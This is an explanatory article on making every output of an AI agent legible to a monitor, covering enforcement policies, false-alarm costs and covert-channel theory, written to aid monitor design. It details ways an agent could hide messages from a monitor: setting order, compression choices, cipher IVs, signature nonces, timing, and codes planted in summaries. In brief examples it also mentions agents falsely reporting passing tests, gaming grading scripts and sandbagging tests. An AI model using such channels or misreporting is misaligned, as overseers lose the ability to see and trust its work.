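# Requiring every output of an AI agent to be legible to a monitor: enforcement, false alarms and cost

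## What the requirement asks and what it covers

Output legibility is a proposed safety rule for AI agents under which a developer releases an agent's output only if a monitor can read it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, in a loop. The model takes in the state of the task, picks an action, gets the result and picks again, sometimes for hours and without a person approving each step.

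A chatbot produces replies for its user to read, but an agent produces much more. During one programming job, it may edit source code, draw a chart, compress a folder, generate a cryptographic key, write notes for itself and send instructions to other agents. An artifact is anything an agent produces that outlasts the step that made it, whether a file, a code change, an image, an archive or a message. Artifacts accumulate quickly. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

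The monitor is the person, model or program that inspects these outputs and can pass, change or block them. It can judge only what it can read. If it cannot open an archive, it can still see the archive's name, size and sender. But a harmless archive and a harmful one can match on all three, in which case the monitor has to give both the same verdict.

It also matters when the monitor checks the work and what it sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several positions for a human overseer, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions and inspecting the final artifact. An overseer who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, and one whom the agent consults after an irreversible step has received "notification rather than control". A legibility rule therefore has to make the monitor check the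 artifact itself before it is released.

### The definition of legible

An output is legible if a specified monitor can work out what it means or does, given specified tools and a specified amount of time. The same output can therefore be legible to one reader and not to another. A compiled program is illegible to an accountant with a text editor, but partly legible to a security engineer who has a week and a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions. A policy that says only "all outputs must be readable" cannot be tested, because it does not specify the monitor, the tools or the time.

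Research on chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers or acts, has made this idea more precise. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and O for the resulting action. Monitoring the chain of thought can help detect a property of the action, such as whether it is harmful, only if the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X) is above zero, which means that Z carries some information about the action beyond what the prompt already gives. The paper also distinguishes an ideal monitor, with perfect knowledge of the system, from a practical one, which works from imperfect approximations and may be unable to use that information.

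Legibility to a monitor can be measured. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), researchers altered an agent's input, checked whether its behaviour changed in response, and then tested whether a monitor could infer the change in reasoning behind it. DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts text in whole blocks, was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote shorter chains of thought. This kind of score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor could raise it without any change in the model.

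The requirement has to specify who must be able to read the outputs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a human reader and treats the result as a lower bound, presumably because a capable machine monitor can follow at least what a person can.

A reader needs background knowledge to understand even plain English outputs. Baronchelli and coworkers had populations of ten agents play a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no colour information. In a follow-up with 20 new populations, pairs of agents from the same population agreed on an object's name 63% of the time by the final rounds, compared with 16% for pairs from different populations. A monitor with a dictionary could read the words but would need a record of how that group had used them to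 know which object an agent meant.

The definition of legibility should account for the time a reviewer has, because agents act fast. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful human oversight requires real-time monitoring with the power to override. An output that takes an afternoon to understand is illegible to a reviewer with five minutes, unless the developer makes the agent wait.

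### Legible, true, faithful and safe

People often want three further things from an output, and legibility guarantees none of them.

A legible output can still be untrue, unfaithful to the model's reasoning, or unsafe. A note reading "all tests pass" is clear, but false if the agent never ran the tests. An agent can write that it chose a method for its speed when it chose the method because a grading script rewarded it. Any database administrator can read a one-line command that deletes every customer record. An illegible output can also be harmless, such as a compressed file of old weather readings that no one can open.

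A reader can still miss errors in a readable output. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, while researchers recorded their actions, gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks or misread evidence of a defect that was in front of them. The sample is small, but the conditions favoured the reviewers, who had ordinary code on a screen and time to look at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people must supervise the agent while it runs.

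A legibility rule makes it possible for a reviewer to understand an output, but it does not ensure that the reviewer reads it. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), if a person only has to approve or reject, someone "who understands nothing about the output" can satisfy the requirement.

### One code change with six artifacts

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to speed up the web page that shows its weekly sales. The agent returns a code change, a bundle of edits that someone must approve before it takes effect. The bundle contains six items.

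| Item | What a person sees | What a machine reads |
|---|---|---|
| Python edit | Added and removed lines of code, with comments | Instructions; the interpreter ignores the comments |
| Minified script | One enormous line full of one-letter names | Instructions with the same effect as the original JavaScript |
| PNG chart | Bars, axes and a title | A header, compressed colour values for every pixel, and optional text fields that most viewers never display |
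| Gzip dataset | A notice that a binary file has changed, or gibberish in a text editor | A compressed stream that unpacks into a table of sales |
| List of file hashes | File names, each beside 64 random-looking characters | Fingerprints to compare with those it computes from the files |
| Public key | A short block of random-looking letters and digits | Numbers for checking signatures or encrypting messages |

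A competent reviewer needs little besides time to check the Python edit. The minified script is harder to check because minifying removes spacing and comments and shortens names so that the page loads faster. A formatting tool can restore the line breaks, but not the original names and comments.

The chart is the item most likely to mislead, because it looks like the easiest to read. A person can take in the bars at a glance, but the file also contains hundreds of thousands of colour values. A program can easily detect a difference of one step in 256 that the eye cannot see. This makes steganography possible, which means hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary. The dataset looks opaque, but one standard command opens it. It may contain two million rows, which are legible to a program that computes totals but hardly legible to a person.

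Hashes and keys are different because a monitor can't interpret them by reading alone. Nobody can recover a file from its hash. A monitor that has the files can recompute the hashes and check that they match, but without the files it sees only random-looking characters. A public key should also look random. The monitor can check that the key has a valid form and look it up in a register of known keys, but it can't tell from the key itself who holds the matching private key.

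### Four ways to enforce the rule

The simplest policy is to reject whatever the monitor cannot read. This policy accepts the Python edit and rejects the minified script, the archive and the key. It is easy to implement, and it gives the agent a reason to submit plainer work, such as an uncompressed sales table. However, some legitimate artifacts, such as public keys, have no more readable version.

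A monitor can instead rewrite each output into a canonical form, a single standard version that replaces all equivalent ones. For code, a formatter imposes one layout and removes the comments. For the chart, a program reads the pixels, drops the text fields and writes a new file. For prose, the developer uses a paraphraser, a trusted model that rewords a text while keeping its meaning. Rewriting removes many of the incidental choices that could serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information through a feature that was not meant to carry it. It can also remove useful information, such as a comment that explained an odd line of code. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* contrasts two meanings of legibility. The paper calls a decision legible when its maker has recorded it in the maker's own terms, so that a peer can assess it. The political scientist James Scott used the word in 1998 for the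 simplification that lets a state count things and destroys local knowledge in the process. Canonical forms are legible in Scott's sense, and a developer who adopts them should expect some of the losses he described. The method fails for hashes and keys, because changing one character makes them useless.

Under a third policy, the developer requires the source and rebuilds the artifact from it. The agent hands over the original JavaScript, the raw sales table and the script that draws the chart. The monitor reads these, runs the minifier, compressor and plotting program itself, and ships its own results. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same file bit for bit, the monitor can also compare the agent's copy with its own. The agent doesn't need to supply a source for the hash list, because the monitor can compute it. The key is again an exception, because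 it is drawn at random and there is no source to rebuild it from.

Under the last policy, provenance, the developer accepts an artifact only if a trusted tool made it and attached an attestation, a digital signature stating what the artifact is and where it came from. For example, a company's key service can generate the key and sign it without the agent choosing any of its characters. Of the four policies, only this one handles the key well, because it doesn't require the monitor to read the key. The monitor relies on the tool instead, and must also account for what the agent fed into the tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* counts signed artifacts among the evidence available when someone delegates work to an agent, but leaves open whether the reported completion of the job is truthful, lawful and independently checkable.

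### What the rule costs

These policies have four drawbacks. The first is false positives, which are legitimate outputs that the monitor flags, changes or blocks. Harmful outputs are presumably rare, so false positives can far outnumber real detections. If a company's agents produced 10,000 outputs a day, one of them harmful, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours of work a day.

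Lost capability is the useful work that an agent can no longer do, or does worse, because its outputs must be readable. For example, models can pass strings of numbers, called neuralese, directly to one another instead of text. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. They also generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, and were up to 14.6% more accurate. A developer who requires text gives up gains of that kind. It is unclear how large they would be for commercial agents doing ordinary work.

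Delay is the time an artifact spends waiting to be read, rewritten or rebuilt. The money goes to computing, extra model calls and staff. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, thorough testing of multi-step agents before deployment already costs more than most deployers can afford. A legibility rule adds a further cost for every output after deployment.

Rejecting files outright is quick and takes little computing, but it produces the most false positives. Rebuilding files spares many legitimate ones from rejection, but it takes more time and computing.

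### Who asks for legibility today

Microsoft has come close to demanding this explicitly. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that it runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027. Scribner adds that it prohibits the models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes its rationale: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". That prohibition covers reasoning and messages, but not other outputs such as a compressed dataset.

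*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves open what form a legibility requirement should take. It warns of "legibility collapse", in which agents that work together drift into compressed signals and private shorthand because these are efficient. It names three possible responses: keep every action and its reasoning legible, build tools that interpret the traces agents leave, or produce separate legible artefacts to fill the gap in oversight. The requirement discussed here combines parts of the first two, since it covers every output and lets the monitor use tools.

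The broadest endorsement is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Legibility is the ninth of ten principles in its companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, an agent's decision-making, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, should be represented "in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users, and affected external parties". People should be able to understand what an agent did, as well as reconstruct it, which the report covers under a separate principle of auditability. The guidance is that developers should build interfaces that combine plan summaries, records of tool use and indicators of compliance, and that deployers should decide which consequential decisions the system flags to users as they happen.

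All of this is about making decisions understandable, and a developer could comply without making any files readable. For the retailer's code change, a clear log entry stating that the agent compressed the sales table to save bandwidth would largely satisfy the principle, even if nobody opened the archive. The companion report acknowledges that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the reasoning behind its actions. The log entry could therefore be wrong about what is in the archive, and only a monitor that unpacked the file would detect the error.

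## Theory: how much a readable output can still hide

A monitor can unpack the retailer's sales table, check every figure and still miss a message hidden in the order of the rows. An agent can vary many features of an output without changing its meaning, and a reader who knows which feature to look at can recover a message from the variation. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Their results set limits on what a monitor can detect and show how much hidden information it can remove without detecting it.

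### The untrusted program and the prison warden

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may do the job badly, or it may pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

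Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a file that the program's owner can open later. Others are subtle. A program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and a second program can detect the pattern from the machine's speed. Lampson called this a covert channel. He classed the bill for the program's services separately, as a legitimate channel. The owner has to receive the bill, and the amount on it can encode some of the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Most of an agent's artifacts resemble the bill, since the developer wants them to leave the system.

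Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer rather than the program decides what goes into each channel. For example, the customer works out the price from the vendor's published rates, and the program can only accept or refuse the job. A developer who rebuilds an agent's archive from its source does much the same thing. But Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Enforcement could also require a lot of resources, so he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit the channels' capacity instead of closing them.

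In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's staff, and the warden, like a monitor enforcing a legibility rule, insists on being able to read everything. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they want each message to include extra digits that authenticate the sender. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a later paper by Simmons, summarised his finding that the prisoners can give up some of these digits and use them for hidden text. With 20 bits of authentication, for example, they could hide eight bits and keep 12 to guard against forgery. The open message doesn't change, so reading it more closely doesn't help the warden.

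Simmons's warden can alter messages as well as read them. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) recall in *Provably Secure Steganography* that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case they carried a hidden message. Censors also reworded telegrams. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

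A warden who only reads letters has to detect which ones carry hidden messages. Rewriting the letters removes that need but damages some innocent ones. The mathematics differs between the two cases, and the results are much more favorable for the warden who rewrites.

### What a monitor can miss by reading

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined the security of a hidden message in terms of probability. Let C be the distribution of an agent's ordinary outputs, which gives the probability of each possible output when there is no hidden message. Let S be the distribution when there is one. Cachin measured the difference with relative entropy, also called KL divergence:

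D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible output x and gives the average strength of the evidence, in bits, that an ordinary output provides for C over S. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition that a hiding scheme is perfectly secure if this divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

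Suppose an agent signs its emails "Regards" 90% of the time and "Best wishes" 10% of the time. If it used the sign-off to send one random-looking bit per email, each version would appear half the time. The relative entropy between the ordinary and message-carrying sign-offs is then about 0.53 bits per email. If a single email is equally likely to be ordinary or to carry a hidden bit, the monitor's best rule is to flag only "Best wishes", which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Over 20 emails, an ordinary agent would use "Best wishes" twice on average and an agent sending hidden bits would use it ten times, so the monitor would rarely be wrong.

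Now suppose the agent ordinarily uses each sign-off half the time. The random-looking bit leaves the distribution unchanged, so D is zero. Every email, and every sequence of emails, is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one, so the monitor's best possible accuracy is 50%.

On an even mix of the two kinds, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. TV is 0.4 in the 90/10 case, which gives the 70%, and zero when D is zero. Even a more intelligent monitor can't do better from the output alone.

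Cachin's definition allows the observer unlimited computing power, which no real monitor has. Hopper and colleagues therefore defined security against an observer with limited time. This observer knows the hiding method and the distribution of ordinary outputs, chooses the hidden text, and lacks only the secret key that the sender and recipient share. He receives either outputs that carry the hidden text or ordinary ones, and has to say which. The scheme is secure if no observer with limited time can do noticeably better than guessing.

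Cryptographers have proved that a sender who can draw samples of ordinary outputs can hide messages from every fast detector if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. A fast detector that caught every possible hidden message would mean that they don't exist, which would also undermine passwords and digital signatures.

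The proof requires the sender to draw perfect, independent samples of ordinary output. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human sender may be unable to do this and that a real warden would exploit the failure. The proof also requires ordinary outputs to vary, because an agent cannot hide a message if its situation allows only one plausible output.

Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* proved that a perfectly secure scheme can hide information at a steady positive rate, at least when each part of the ordinary output is drawn independently from the same distribution. According to the paper, in the few perfectly secure schemes known earlier, the share of hidden information shrank towards zero as the output grew. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only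 if it comes from a coupling, a joint distribution that links messages to outputs while leaving the overall frequency of each unchanged. The scheme that conveys the most information uses the coupling with the lowest entropy, or unpredictability.

A perfectly hidden message can carry no more information than the entropy of the ordinary output. That entropy is one bit for the 50/50 sign-off, 0.47 bits for the 90/10 sign-off, and zero for a sign-off that never changes. A developer can therefore reduce how much an undetectable message could carry by making the agent's outputs more predictable.

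Prose from a language model is unpredictable in many places, and the model computes the probability of each next word, so the theory is unusually close to practice here. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counted 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them. Several of the hiding methods leave the model's distribution exactly unchanged, but the survey lists as unsolved how to combine that property with error-free recovery of the message and little computation. Such difficulties may slow a real sender down, but a monitor cannot rely on them lasting.

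### How many bits survive a rewriter

Suppose the monitor puts every output through a rewriter before release. The agent wants to convey a hidden message W and produces an output X. The rewriter turns X into Y, and the recipient sees only Y. The recipient then learns at most

I(W;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ M

where M is the number of distinct values that Y can take. I(W;Y) is the information that Y gives about W. It can't exceed H(Y), the entropy of Y, because an output can't reveal more than it contains. And the entropy of something with M possible values is greatest when all of them are equally likely, in which case it is log₂ M. Put more simply, a recipient who can receive only M different things can distinguish at most M messages.

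The residual capacity, the number of hidden bits that can still get through after a defence, is at most the logarithm of the number of outputs the rewriter can produce. The developer only has to count those outputs to calculate this bound. It holds whatever the agent's method, intelligence or intentions, and the monitor doesn't have to know what an ordinary output looks like.

An agent can arrange ten independent settings in a configuration file in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways without changing how the program reads them. The order can therefore carry up to about 21.8 bits, more than enough for a six-digit PIN. If the rewriter sorts the settings alphabetically, only one order is possible, so the order carries no information.

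| What the agent can still choose | Distinct results | Most bits they can carry |
|---|---|---|
| The order of all ten settings | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Which five go in each of two sections, with each section sorted | 252 | 8.0 |
| Nothing, because the whole list is sorted | 1 | 0 |

The rewriter in the middle row alphabetises each section, but the agent still chooses which section each item goes in, and that choice can carry hidden information. Ties cause a similar problem. If the rewriter sorts customers by surname and leaves two Smiths in the order the agent wrote them, that order can carry one bit. The developer also has to count everything else that reaches the recipient, such as the file's name and timestamp. Sorting works only where order has no meaning, so a rewriter can't alphabetise the steps of a recipe without ruining it.

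The bound applies to each output separately, so the total amount of information an agent can hide grows with the number of outputs. Hiding a 256-bit encryption key in the order of settings would take 12 unsorted lists of ten settings each.

Hopper and colleagues found a related limit for a warden who may make only certain changes, such as altering no more than a tenth of a document. Let δ be the largest share of ordinary documents that the warden could turn into the same document. No general hiding scheme that must withstand every such warden can reliably carry more than about log₂(1/δ) bits per document. If the warden can turn half of all ordinary documents into the same one, the limit is one bit. If he can do this to only one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits. An unrestricted warden could destroy all the hidden information by replacing each message with a fresh, independently chosen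 one. The theory has to restrict him because this would also destroy the open message.

### Why some capacity always remains

A paraphraser that preserves the meaning of an output also preserves any message hidden in that meaning. Suppose the retailer's agent finds four equally good ways to speed up the sales page and recommends one. Its choice can carry two bits of hidden information. A paraphraser can change every word of the recommendation, but it can't change which option is recommended. The monitor could remove the two bits by choosing among the four options itself, but it would then be doing part of the agent's job.

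An output has no residual capacity only if M is one, which means that the monitor could have known the output in advance. The monitor can compute a list of file hashes for itself, but it can't know a diagnosis, a design or an answer to an open question in advance. Those outputs are useful because they depend on what the agent has found out or decided, and anything that depends on the agent's decisions can carry a message.

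Whether the agent sends a report at all can also carry a message. The report's arrival or absence conveys one bit. If the agent can also choose the minute within an hour when it arrives, the timing can convey up to 5.9 bits more. Hopper and colleagues built their model to cover such cases, so a "document" can be an action or an extra half-second pause in a speech. The monitor can hide the timing by releasing all reports on the hour. It can't easily hide a missing report, because it would need a convincing substitute for work the agent hasn't done. Lampson's masking also leaves this channel open, because the program can still refuse the job.

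The US Department of Defense faced this problem when it wrote the security criteria for its computers known as the Orange Book. According to *The Rainbow Books*, the department's series of computer security manuals, the criteria first appeared in August 1983 and became a departmental standard in December 1985. The department accepted that slow covert channels were built deep into the design of any computer that handled several levels of secrecy, and that removing them could be very expensive. It therefore set thresholds for their rates instead of requiring their removal. It classed more than 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and considered less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings. Hopper and colleagues note that later official guidance also recommended limiting the capacity of channels that were too expensive to close, and required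 audits to detect their use.

The principle still makes sense, but the Orange Book's numbers do not suit AI agents. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key leaks in less than five minutes. A company whose agents released 10,000 outputs a day, with one hidden bit in each, would leak about 0.12 bits a second. That is well within the Orange Book's acceptable range, yet it adds up to 39 such keys a day. A developer would do better to set a limit on the total leakage for each agent and each recipient, based on the size of the secrets the agent can reach.

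### Measuring a hidden message by its usefulness

Capacity limits how much an output could hide, but a developer also wants to know whether a particular output contains something the monitor can't read. Cachin's definition is hard to apply to this question because it requires the distribution of ordinary outputs. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this requirement is circular for a model's written reasoning, because the developer would have to know which reasoning is innocent before collecting a sample of it.

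They propose to look at what readers can do with a message. One reader, the Receiver, knows the code if there is one. The other, the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the message Z. For each reader, the usable information I is the improvement in its best achievable score:

I = (score with Z) − (score without Z)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, and the normalised gap expresses it as a share of the Receiver's improvement:

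Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Δ̃ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose two readers must predict whether a trade will make money, and each is right 50% of the time without the message. The message raises the informed reader's accuracy to 90%, a gain of 40 points, and the uninformed reader's to 60%, a gain of 10. The gap is 30 points, and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the uninformed reader misses three quarters of the gain the informed reader gets from the message.

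Anwar and colleagues show that the measure includes Cachin's as a special case, in which the task is to guess whether an output carries a hidden message and the informed reader always knows. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV, which is 0.6 for the agent with the 90/10 sign-off and 1, the maximum, for perfectly secure hiding. So a message that no statistical test could detect can still produce a large gap, provided that it helps someone with a task and the developer tests that task.

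The measure also separates private codes from public ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. An untrained model predicted the loan decision from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, at about 88%, and there was no positive gap. The summaries contained a code, but any capable reader could use it, including a monitor.

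#### The test on six channels

The most relevant test for a legibility rule used a similar loan task. The researchers trained a model to encode an applicant's nationality in a summary and to decide the loan from that summary. Of the six encodings they tried, two used formatting, two used wording or sentence structure, and two used the meaning of the text, for instance by interpreting the same facts favourably or unfavourably. Nationality completely determined the correct decision. The applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time, so a reader who didn't know the code could not be expected to do better than that.

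The model that knew the code scored 100% in all six cases. The Sentinel, trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, scored between 48% and 74% on the encoded ones. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points, so the measure detected every channel. The researchers also tried paraphrasing the summaries, reasoning that a summary probably contained a code if rewording it made the model that knew the code less accurate. This test missed the two channels based on meaning, where that model's accuracy stayed at 95% or above after aggressive rewording.

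Some of the larger gaps need careful interpretation. Part of the 52-point gap for a formatting channel came from the Sentinel's unfamiliarity with the style of those summaries. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. The same step didn't help with a meaning-based channel that had a 48-point gap. Its summaries included invented risk categories that misled the Sentinel and that the informed reader had learned to ignore.

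The result is good evidence that the measure can find codes that survive rewording. It is weaker evidence about codes in general, because the researchers planted all six codes, gave each a single purpose, and knew which question to ask.

#### The choice of reader and task

The gap depends heavily on the Sentinel. In another experiment, one model learned to track coin flips using two code words, and another learned to do it using four. The four-word model's normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the words, but 0.29 when the two-word model was the Sentinel. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason about the messages also reduced the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

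A positive gap shows that the Sentinel is missing something, but not that anyone hid it, because the Sentinel may just be less capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels of increasing ability. If the gap persists with very capable ones, hiding is the more likely explanation. A model that suspects a test could also deliberately perform badly on it, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

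How legible a text is depends just as much on the task. The researchers scrambled the letters in solutions to maths problems with a simple cipher but left the numerals alone. When the task was to give the answer, the gap was close to zero, since the numerals were enough. When the task was to detect a remark about being under evaluation, the gap grew sharply as they scrambled more of the words.

Anwar and colleagues proved that no finite set of tasks is complete, because there is always some message that produces no gap on those tasks but a positive gap on another. The message only has to concern something unrelated to every task in the set. They also proved that a gap can disappear when the test leaves out part of the context. For example, an instruction to reverse today's default setting is useless to a reader who doesn't know the setting, even if that reader knows the code. A developer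 can respond by testing for the harms that matter most, such as leaked passwords or plans to disable a safeguard, under conditions as close as possible to real use. The test requires a safe place to replay messages, and it misses any message whose effect comes after the test ends.

The measure can also guide a defence. The researchers trained a small model to reword the coin-flip messages, rewarding it for a low gap and penalising it if the informed reader's answer changed. The Sentinel could read the reworded messages, and they remained just as useful to the informed reader, so the gap nearly disappeared. Making the hidden content legible is better for a monitor than deleting it, because the monitor can then evaluate it.

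### From possible channels to actual use

This mathematics can't establish whether real models use such channels. The log₂ M bound is the same for an honest agent and a dishonest one. An agent that lists ten settings in no deliberate order hides nothing, but the bound is still 21.8 bits. The proofs about perfect hiding assume that the sender and recipient already share a key, and they don't show whether two agents would ever come to share one.

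Anwar and colleagues planted codes in their experiments because they judged that current models were only beginning to be able to hide messages. They also reproduce a passage of strangely worded reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model. They could not tell whether the wording was an attempt at a code or a harmless quirk.

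## Theory: code, compressed data and encrypted data

The odd passage that o3 wrote at least consists of English words, whereas the legitimate gzip archive and public key in the retailer's code change look like random bytes. The archive looks random because a compressor has removed its patterns, and the key because nobody should be able to guess it. Code poses a different problem, because a reviewer can read every line of a program and still not know what it will do.

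### Why compressed and encrypted files look alike

Scanners often use byte entropy to measure how random a file looks. A byte is a group of eight bits, so it has 256 possible values. If fᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value i, the byte entropy is

H = −Σ fᵢ · log₂ fᵢ

where the sum runs over the values that occur. H is zero for a file that repeats a single byte. It reaches its maximum, 8 bits per byte, when all 256 values are equally common. English prose usually scores between four and five, because some letters are much more common than others and most byte values never occur.

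Encrypted files score close to 8 because ciphers are designed to avoid patterns, which could give an outsider clues to the contents. Compressed files approach 8 because a compressor shortens a file by removing whatever is predictable. If its output scored only 7, another program could shorten it by about an eighth by giving the common values shorter codes, and a good compressor leaves little room for such savings.

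*EnCoD* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) measured 10,000 fragments of common file types. In fragments of 2,048 bytes, the scores of ZIP, RAR, JPEG and MP3 data overlapped with those of data encrypted with AES, a standard cipher. Only PNG images were clearly distinct. Trained classifiers do better than this simple score but still make mistakes.

The opening bytes of a file give a slightly better clue. *Differential Area Analysis for Ransomware Attack Detection within Mixed File Datasets* (2021) reports average scores of about five for the start of encrypted files and four for compressed ones, although gzip was an exception. The difference may come from the labels and tables that many formats have at the start. If so, the monitor is detecting those, and they are weak evidence about the contents.

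Byte entropy also ignores order. A file that repeats the bytes 0 to 255 in order scores exactly 8, yet anyone could predict its next byte. A high score therefore doesn't show that a file is random, let alone encrypted.

### The recompression check

Anyone can decompress a gzip file because the method is public and, unlike decryption, needs no secret key. De Gaspari and colleagues note that a suitable parser, a program that splits a file into its parts, can in principle identify compressed content. They studied statistical tests because investigators often have only fragments of a file. A monitor that receives the agent's whole file doesn't have to guess from its randomness whether it is compressed or encrypted.

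It can check the retailer's archive in four steps:

1. Decompress the archive in an isolated environment, and stop if the output exceeds a set size. The limit matters because a small gzip file can expand about a thousandfold.
2. Inspect the result like any other sales table. If it is another archive, open that too. If it is random-looking data that no approved decoder can open, reject it.
3. Compress the table again with one fixed version of one program, at fixed settings, leaving the file name and timestamp blank.
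4. Compare the new archive with the agent's, or release the new one in its place.

The last two steps are necessary because many different gzip files can decompress to the same data. In the text "banana banana", a compressor can spell out the second word or insert an instruction to copy six characters from seven places back. Each such choice can carry one hidden bit, and a large table offers thousands of them. Decompression discards these choices, so inspecting the decompressed table can't reveal them. Recompression allows only one archive for each table, so the compressed format adds no residual capacity. A message hidden in the order of the rows would survive unless the monitor also sorted the rows.

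The two archives can differ even when the agent has hidden nothing, because it may have used another version of the compressor or a different setting. A monitor that blocked every mismatch would produce many false positives. It can avoid them by releasing its own archive instead of the agent's. Comparison is mainly useful when the exact bytes matter, for example because someone has already signed the agent's file.

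The check works only for lossless compression, which preserves the data exactly. Decoding a JPEG photograph and compressing it again usually changes the picture slightly.

### Ciphertext, keys and random numbers

Encrypted data has no public decoder, so the monitor needs the key, and it shouldn't simply accept one from the agent afterwards. The extreme case is the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message. Any one-time pad ciphertext can be decrypted to any message of the same length with a suitable key, so an agent could always supply a key that reveals an innocent text.

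Under key escrow, the monitor holds a copy of every key before an agent may use it. The monitor decrypts and inspects each ciphertext, and rejects any that its keys can't decrypt. This makes the contents legible, but the collection of keys becomes a valuable target for thieves. The agent may also still be able to send hidden data, because some common ways of using AES begin with a random 128-bit value that the recipient can see. An agent that picks this value can hide up to 128 bits in it with each file, even if the monitor reads the whole message.

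A trusted service removes that choice by encrypting messages for the agent. The agent submits the plain text and names a recipient. Once the monitor has approved the text, the service draws the random values, encrypts the message and sends it. The same service can generate keys and sign files. Signing matters because many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and an agent that could choose the number could hide a message in it, much as Simmons's prisoners could with their authentication digits.

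Agents also need random numbers for simulations and statistical samples. The service can supply a short random seed, which a fixed public program expands into as many numbers as the task requires. The monitor can regenerate a gigabyte of random-looking data from the seed and compare it with the agent's copy. If the agent could keep requesting seeds, it could encode information in its choice of which one to use, up to eight bits with 256 seeds. The service can prevent this by issuing one seed per task.

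This arrangement makes the developer depend on a service that handles every secret and whose failure would stop the agents' work. It also doesn't cover ciphertext from outside the company. If a bank asks the retailer's agent to forward an encrypted statement, the retailer has no key to put in escrow. The monitor can verify the bank's signature and confirm that the agent forwarded the file unchanged, but it has to trust the bank about the contents.

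### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even the Python edit poses a problem, because the reviewer wants to know how the program will behave. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of what a program computes, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

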